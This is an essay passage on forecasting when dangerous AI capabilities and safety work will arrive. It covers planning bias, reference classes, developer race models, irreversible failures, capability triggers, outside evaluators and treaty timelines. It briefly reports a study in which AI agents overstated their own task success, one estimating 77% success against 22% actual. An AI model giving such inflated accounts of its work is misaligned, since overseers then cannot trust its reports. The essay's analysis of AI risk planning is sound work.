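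A partial reply is that the danger begins when the first developer succeeds, whereas safety may require every developer to be ready. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of building a dangerous capability by a certain date and an 80% chance of having their safeguards ready by then. If the companies' outcomes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one builds the capability, but only a 33% chance that all five have their safeguards ready. A dangerous capability can therefore arrive early even if most companies are behind schedule. The effect is weaker if the companies use similar methods, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together.

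AI forecasts haven't all erred in the same direction either. Since 2022 most forecasters have expected capabilities to arrive later than they did, company leaders have mostly expected them to arrive earlier than they did, and experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in a virus laboratory. Regulators have overestimated the cost of rules at least as often as they have underestimated it.

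*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers, argues that when forecasts predict capabilities too late, safety researchers are permanently trying to catch up. Its evidence includes a 2021 contest in which skilled forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks and AI experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecasts were closer to the actual results than the superforecasters' were. The review treats this record as evidence that AI is unpredictable, but consistent underestimates would suggest bias, which a government could correct by moving the forecast dates earlier.

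### How two errors can use up a margin

The government in the earlier example expects a dangerous capability in 48 months and expects the safety work to take 36, which leaves 12 months to spare. If the capability takes c times as long as forecast and the safety work takes s times as long as forecast, the margin in months is 48c − 36s. The safety work finishes in time as long as s is less than 1⅓ times c.

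| Time until the capability arrives | Time the safety work takes | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|
| 48 months (as forecast) | 36 months (as forecast) | 12 |
| 67.2 months (1.4 times the forecast) | 50.4 months (1.4 times the forecast) | 16.8 |
| 48 months (as forecast) | 50.4 months (1.4 times the forecast) | −2.4 |
| 33.6 months (0.7 times the forecast) | 36 months (as forecast) | −2.4 |
| 33.6 months (0.7 times the forecast) | 50.4 months (1.4 times the forecast) | −16.8 |
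| 33.6 months (0.7 times the forecast) | 33.6 months (as above, with AI doing half the work three times as fast) | 0 |

Either error alone makes the safety work a couple of months late, which a short pause could fix, but both together make it almost a year and a half late. The multipliers are invented, though, and someone who thinks forecasters have already corrected for fast progress would not adjust the capability's date, which would reduce the shortfall to 2.4 months.

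AI's help could make up the whole shortfall. If AI tripled the speed of half the safety work, that half would take 8.4 months instead of 25.2, and the total would fall from 50.4 months to 33.6. The safety work would then finish just as the capability arrived.

The tripled speed is probably the least reliable number in the example. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take them longest. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, whether or not the programmers could use AI. But they expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down. So a team can have a good sense of its own work and still be wrong about how much AI will help.

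AI agents have been poor judges of their own work too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents how likely they were to have completed their tasks. In the worst case, Google's Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average but had succeeded on only 22% of tasks.

An error like that could cancel the time saved. Suppose AI attempts its half of the safety work in 8.4 months, and people then redo whatever it got wrong at their ordinary speed. If AI gets 77% of the work right, that half takes 14.2 months. If it gets only 22% right, that half takes 28.1 months, which is longer than people would have needed without AI. Both totals assume that people find every mistake. Telling the agents to look for bugs made their estimates more accurate, but the agents were still overconfident. Newer agents may judge their own work better, and a team could find out by checking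 a sample of it before relying on the rest.

### Choosing a reference class for AI

Nobody can calculate the right multipliers from experience, because there has been no AI catastrophe and nobody has completed a programme to align superintelligence. A planner can use evidence from other kinds of project, but has to choose which kind. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. His chance of living to 61 looks quite good if we count him among fifty-year-old Englishmen and much worse if we count him among people with tuberculosis. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as for those who define it as a frequency, so a forecaster can't avoid it by calling a number a personal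 judgment.

The next table corrects the 36-month safety plan using delays researchers have found in several kinds of work. It keeps the capability at 48 months.

| Reference class | Extra time | Corrected plan | Margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dated safety goals | Little or none for most | About 36 months | About 12 |
| Public-sector IT projects, typical delay | 24% | 44.6 months | 3.4 |
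| Projects used to correct the schedule of a Swiss nuclear waste store, 50% risk of delay | 40% | 50.4 months | −2.4 |
| Psychology students' theses, average delay | 64% | 59.0 months | −11.0 |
| The same class as for the Swiss store, 20% risk of delay | 104% | 73.4 months | −25.4 |

Several of these are defensible. Alignment research involves a lot of software, like an IT project. It also has few precedents, like a nuclear waste store, and an uncertain result, like a thesis. But it probably differs from all of them more than most IT projects differ from one another. Each comparison is therefore an analogy, which may be useful but doesn't deserve the trust that reference class forecasting has earned in construction.

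*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a philosophy paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce that problem when someone makes many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual prediction. A company with hundreds of small safety tasks could learn which kinds tend to run late, but a government that has to decide once whether to allow a superintelligence would have no similar set of cases to learn from.

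An outside view can also make a forecaster less worried. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. He says he allowed "hazily" for two outside-view doubts about his own argument. He had no set of past cases to calculate from, so he could hardly have been more exact.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* says that the outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes that have no precedent, which are the kind people fear most from AI. The absence of past AI catastrophes is therefore only weak reassurance, but forecasters also can't use the lack of precedent to work out how much to raise their estimates of the risk.

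### Motives for shading an estimate

Correcting forecasts for honest optimism can mislead if the forecasters have other motives. Besides attracting investors, saying AGI is close can help developers resist regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by arguing that the rules would harm the United States in a race with China. The paper expresses doubt that such a race has begun.

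A campaigner for a pause also has a reason to predict an early date, because it makes the danger seem urgent. The developer and the campaigner might then agree about the date but disagree about the risk and the downsides of a pause. A regulator may describe a danger as large when asking for a bigger budget, but as small after approving a system that turns out to be faulty.

Suppose the true risk from a system is 2%, but the developer claims 1% and a campaigner claims 10%. A government that doubles every estimate to be cautious will get the developer's figure right but raise the campaigner's to 20%, so it needs to know whose estimate it is correcting.

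### How rivals respond to forecasts

A forecast about AI can change what AI companies do, whereas a cost estimate for a railway doesn't change how hard the ground is. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, which began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip and became a target for the whole industry. Chip companies tried to keep up with the trend because they expected their competitors to.

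*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an economic model of two companies choosing how fast to develop AI. Each can race at full speed, pause or do anything in between, while safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies run a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. They can avoid this risk if they "pace", or keep level with safety research.

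In the simplest version, the disaster risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets. Starting level with each other and with safety, the companies do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where λ is the yearly risk of disaster, g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, and α − β is how fast each company's profits grow if both race. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety research moves at 60% of full speed. Racing then adds four percentage points of growth, so the companies should prefer to pace if the risk of disaster is above 4% a year.

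Now suppose the companies think the risk is 5%, and a government's experts publish more cautious forecasts. The experts put the risk at 6% but say that safety research will move at only 30% of full speed. The companies would now need a risk of at least 7% to prefer pacing, so they race. Both changes were cautious, but the slower forecast for safety research made pacing less attractive, and this outweighed the effect of the higher risk estimate.

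In the model, companies care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they cared about the harm to everyone else. Only racing is stable at low risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. In between, both are stable, so what each company does depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. A widely believed forecast that a rival is about to race could then help start the race.

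Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide new capabilities before releasing them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that would stop developing dangerous AI only if their rivals stopped too. When they can't observe one another well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people playing a simplified race. Risky choices helped players advance faster but raised their own risk of losing out, and they did not know exactly when the game would end. Falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. A company that hears its rival is a year ahead might do the same, although its managers could lose far more than the players.

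Forecasts are harder to score when companies react to them. If a warning persuades companies to slow down, the danger arrives later than the forecaster predicted, and she looks too pessimistic. A confident forecast that safeguards will be ready could encourage companies to move so fast that the safeguards aren't ready in time. Forecasters can avoid some of this problem by predicting one date if companies race and another if they slow down.

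### When a failure can't be undone

NASA made the Shuttle much safer after accidents exposed its main dangers. If an AI disaster killed everyone or permanently removed people from power, nobody could use its lessons to correct the next forecast. Yudkowsky's comparison with a space probe depends on this point, because the first real use of a superintelligence may be a test that people can't repeat.

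That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on planners being biased. Suppose a company can release a system now and gain $100 billion, or wait a year for a test that reliably detects a dangerous fault. Waiting reduces the gain to $95 billion, and a faulty system earns nothing. The company correctly believes there is a 10% chance of the fault. If the fault would cost $20 billion to repair, releasing now is worth $88 billion on average and waiting is worth $85.5 billion. If the fault would cause $1 trillion of irreversible damage, releasing now loses $10 billion on average, while waiting is still worth $85.5 billion. The company should wait in that case even though its forecast is well calibrated.

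Many AI failures will be reversible. OpenAI and others learned a good deal from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and they can use those lessons to better forecast how well a test environment will hold. It is less clear how much people can learn from such incidents about much more capable systems. Delay also has irreversible effects, since some people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

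Decision-makers who allow for irreversible harm should be careful not to count it twice. If analysts double the probability of a disaster because it would be permanent, and ministers then demand an extra-low probability for the same reason, the final standard may be much stricter than anyone intended. Padding also builds up when several people add it. A 36-month estimate becomes 79 months if an engineer, her department and a minister each add 30%. It is easier to see how much caution has been added if analysts keep the estimate as accurate as possible and decision-makers allow for caution when they decide.

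### Whether wider ranges favour caution

A general correction for overprecision is easier to justify than one for bias, because it doesn't require errors to share a direction. Friedman's officials and Carlini's readers were badly overprecise, but the Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, and the AI experts in the 2016 survey were about as confident as they should have been.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* explains that reference class forecasting corrects a forecast's range as well as its best guess, by widening the range to match that of similar projects. For AI, the width is as hard to calculate as the average, because both should come from similar past cases, which we lack. Evidence from other fields suggests that most ranges should be wider, but not by how much.

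A wider range makes a safe plan look riskier and a hopeless plan look better. Suppose the best estimate is that safety work will finish 16.8 months too late, as in the example, and that errors follow a bell curve. With a typical error of six months, the chance of finishing in time is about 0.3%. With a typical error of two years, it is about 24%. If a government was about to ban a technology because it was sure that safety work would fail, wider ranges would be a reason to reconsider.

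The surveys of officials are also a poor guide to very small probabilities. Officials rated many true statements as unlikely, but a large share of the survey's statements were true, whereas deadly epidemics are rare. The surveys therefore don't justify raising a 0.3% forecast of such an epidemic a hundredfold. Correcting overprecision means moving a forecast towards how often similar events happen, which may be well below 50%.

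Wide ranges support flexibility more consistently. Suppose a government can pause AI development now for $10 billion, or spend $1 billion on the ability to pause later for the same $10 billion if safety work runs late. If there is a 31% chance of needing the pause, the flexible plan costs $4.1 billion on average. If there is a 95% chance, it costs $10.5 billion on average, and pausing now is cheaper. The flexible plan also works only if somebody notices in time that the safety work is late.

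Overprecision is a clear reason for caution when a safety assessment depends on several claims that all have to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system was too weak to help much with cyber attacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming they were independent. If reviewers who claim 99.3% confidence are right only 97% of the time, the actual chance that all seven hold is about 81%.

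Barrett and colleagues used only a fragment of a full assessment, so adding more components could make the problem worse. Independent arguments for the same claim would reduce it.

### Triggers, spare time and outside evaluators

Governments and companies can make some decisions depend less on dates, for example by committing in advance to adopt a safeguard once AI reaches a measured capability. A company might promise to tighten its security as soon as a model can complete a certain set of hacking tasks. The company would have to act then, even if that was two years earlier than expected.

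Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the trigger for a policy to the problem it addresses. Security rules should depend on what a system is found capable of before its release, while help for workers can depend on measured job losses. They also suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they are wary of automatic "trip wires" and would rather use such measurements to prompt a review. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown difficult benchmarks without causing a dramatic change in policy, and people tend to dispute what a threshold means once a system has crossed it.

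A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose a dangerous system could do tasks of a certain length, and a company sets its trigger at a quarter of that length. The length of the tasks AI can do has to double twice to get from the trigger to the dangerous level. If each doubling takes four months, the company has eight months to act. If progress then becomes twice as fast, it has four. The company doesn't have to forecast when AI will reach the trigger, but it still has to forecast how long AI will take to get from there to the dangerous level.

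Eight months may be enough to install a filter that already works, but safety work that takes 50 months has to begin long before any trigger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes between research that could take many years and "anytime" measures that a developer can apply whenever it needs them. It argues that developers need an anytime approach because nobody can rule out AGI before 2030, even if slower research might eventually bring greater benefits.

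Spare time helps with work that has to start early, and a planner can add it to the schedule without knowing which problem will use it. But she can add it only if the time is available. In the example, safety work takes 50.4 months and the capability arrives after 33.6, so a longer schedule would make the forecast more accurate but wouldn't finish the safeguard any sooner. The team would have to start sooner, attempt less or get someone to slow the capability down. Managers may also take away unused time when a project seems to be going well.

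Sarma and colleagues describe the common argument that it is better to prepare early for AGI because preparing too little would be much worse than preparing too much. They point out that people could use this argument to defend almost any spending on safety. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. They recommend starting with things that are useful on any timeline, such as staff who can test AI systems.

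Outside evaluators can help because they have no schedule of their own to defend. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in people from outside the developer whose job is to find flaws in its safety assessment. An evaluator who can see unreleased systems may also reduce the secrecy that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But evaluators may depend on the developer for access, and as outsiders they may expect its next system to arrive later than its engineers do. They are more useful for checking what a system can do now than for predicting when its successor will arrive.

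Triggers and outside evaluators can work together, since a trigger is only as reliable as the test that determines whether a model has reached it. A developer that runs its own test has a reason to conclude that its model falls just short of the trigger. An outside evaluator makes that harder, but neither a trigger nor an evaluator can force a company to keep a promise it is free to rewrite.

### Plans for delay are plans too

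If safety projects tend to run late, projects meant to give them more time may run late too. An international slowdown requires negotiations, inspectors and a way to check how chips are being used. People who add 40% to the schedule for alignment research but accept a treaty's schedule without adjustment are applying the evidence about planners selectively.

Suppose governments see that the capability is coming in 33.6 months and that safety work will take 50.4. They plan a treaty that will halve the speed of AI progress after 12 months. The remaining 21.6 months of progress will then take 43.2 months, so the capability will arrive after 55.2 months, 4.8 months after safety work finishes.

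If the treaty takes 40% longer than planned, it begins after 16.8 months. The remaining 16.8 months of progress then take 33.6 months, so the capability arrives after 50.4 months, just as the safety work finishes. If the treaty is also weaker than planned and slows progress to only two-thirds of its former speed, the capability arrives after 42 months, 8.4 months before the safety work finishes. That still halves the gap of 16.8 months that there would be without a treaty.

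Supporters of delay can reply that an expected overrun is a reason to begin negotiating now. That is right if early work is cheap and remains useful whatever happens, as is probably true of research on how to inspect data centres. The argument is weaker for a plan that helps only if every part works on time, such as one in which a company gives up its lead because it expects its rivals to sign an agreement within a year.
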